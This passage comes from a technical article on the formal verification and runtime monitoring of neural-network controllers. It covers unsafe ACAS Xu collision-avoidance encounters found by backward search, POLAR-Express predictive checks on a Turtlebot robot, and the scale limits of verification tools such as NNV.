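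A third encounter lasts 159 s and points to a likely design error. The network receives the direction of the intruder as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees. When the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, this input jumps from one end of the range to the other, although the intruder has hardly moved. A few seconds before the near collision, the advice changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn just as this input jumps. An open-loop proof for states on one side of the jump would not reveal the problem, which lies in the change of advice from one second to the next.

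Random testing would be unlikely to find the more extreme cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, each batch averaged 17 near collisions. In these 150 million encounters, no aircraft flying faster than about 452 ft/s had a near collision, but the backward search found one at 881.6 ft/s. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and were approaching the same one, only about one batch in 14 would contain a near collision.

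Bak and Tran also proved a result for a narrower range of conditions: the rounded system avoids every near collision they checked for if the aircraft with ACAS Xu flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. The proof covered 3.7 million groups and took 32 minutes. When they checked speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, they found an unsafe encounter in the original system at 964.1 ft/s.

The proof checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second, a serious limitation at these speeds. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,200 ft/s cross the 1,000-ft-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the initial sets could extend the method to continuous time. The unsafe encounters are valid without this extension, because the aircraft in them are too close at the moment of a check.

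These results also give more reason to distrust the F-16s' fallback. The networks are unsafe even for two aircraft under ideal conditions, so it matters that the proof of Black-Box Simplex doesn't rely on them.

### Running the analysis online

Closed-loop analysis could also make a runtime monitor less conservative. The F1/10 car's decision module assumed that the car would hold one steering angle for a whole second. Musau and colleagues wanted to replace this assumption with predictions of the network's later commands.

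Yang, Zhan and colleagues (*Case Study*, 2024) tried this with POLAR-Express, a closed-loop reachability tool, on a simulated Turtlebot. This small wheeled robot has a LiDAR and a top speed of 0.22 m/s. Its network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons and had learned to make a left turn in an area without obstacles. The researchers then placed obstacles in its way.

At each predicted step, POLAR-Express computes every command the network could give in the predicted states, then every state those commands could lead to. It represents these sets with Taylor models, each a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the error. Like stars, Taylor models preserve much of the connection between a state and its command. If the predicted states overlap an obstacle, the robot switches to a controller that drives around it. The network takes over again once its own predicted path is clear.

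The added calculation makes the check much slower. The Turtlebot ran a check every 0.2 s. On a laptop, a ten-step prediction fitted into this time, but a 15-step one took 0.26 s on average. The F1/10 program had to finish within 10 or 25 ms on a small onboard computer. In 0.2 s, the Turtlebot moves at most 4.4 cm, but an F1/10 car at 1 m/s would move 20 cm, and its switching threshold would have to allow for that.

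Looking further ahead also made the robot more cautious. Increasing the number of steps from ten to 30 raised the fallback's share of the driving from 27 to 32 per cent and lengthened the journey from 78 s to about 89 s. Because the calculation took longer, the robot also checked its path less often.

The Turtlebot used its LiDAR to find its position on a map and to detect obstacles, but its network received only the position and heading. POLAR-Express therefore did not have to model the LiDAR, the difficulty that had limited Ivanov and colleagues.

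As on the F1/10 car, the program predicts the robot's path under the learned controller but not under the fallback, so the design provides no Simplex guarantee. Yang and colleagues assume that the fallback can always steer the robot to a place where the network can resume control. They acknowledge that the robot might instead reach states from which the network can't recover.

### The present scale of offline proof

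Tools can analyse some very large networks if the question is narrow enough. Tran, Yang and colleagues report that NNV can test the robustness of image classifiers with more than 100 million parameters. Such a test checks whether small changes to a given image alter the network's output. It does not cover a moving vehicle, where the images depend on how the network has steered.

Closed-loop proofs have covered much smaller networks than the camera network that the F1/10 monitor supervised, which had about 1.6 million parameters. The cruise control network had 100 neurons, and the largest network verified on the racing car had 256. The proofs date from 2019 and 2020, so they do not mark the limit of current tools, but scale remains a problem. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), which uses NNV, still describes exact star analysis as often infeasible for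 very large networks or systems with many dimensions. NNV now offers a relaxed version of the triangle method, in which the user accepts a larger over-approximation.

NNV now also varies its method with the problem. According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), it first searches for a counterexample. If it finds none, it attempts a proof by reachability, using an exact or approximate method depending on the size of the network and its input.

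According to Zheng and colleagues, the large general-purpose networks now entering vehicles and drones are hard to verify because of their size and also because a proof needs a precise statement of what the network should do. Nobody may be able to write that statement for an open-ended task such as interpreting a street scene. Their research agenda, which Johnson co-wrote, draws on a seminar at Shonan in Japan. It proposes that engineers stop trying to make the network itself the trusted part of the system and instead prove properties of smaller components and the connections between them, stating the assumptions behind each property.

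In this scheme, offline proof and runtime assurance depend on each other. The proofs supply safety constraints and monitors, and tests reveal likely failures and help set the switching thresholds. A Simplex layer enforces the constraints while the machine runs. The monitors can also detect when an assumption, such as a limit on sensor error or delay, no longer holds.

Bak and Tran's restricted proof would suit this arrangement once extended to continuous time. It applies only above 1,000 ft/s, and an aircraft can easily measure its speed and stop relying on the network below that limit. The assumption behind the racing car's proof is harder to monitor. A program could compare each scan with a map of the corridor and reject scans that show a gap where the map has a wall. But a fallback that steered by the same LiDAR would detect the same false gap, so it would have to brake or use another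 sensor.
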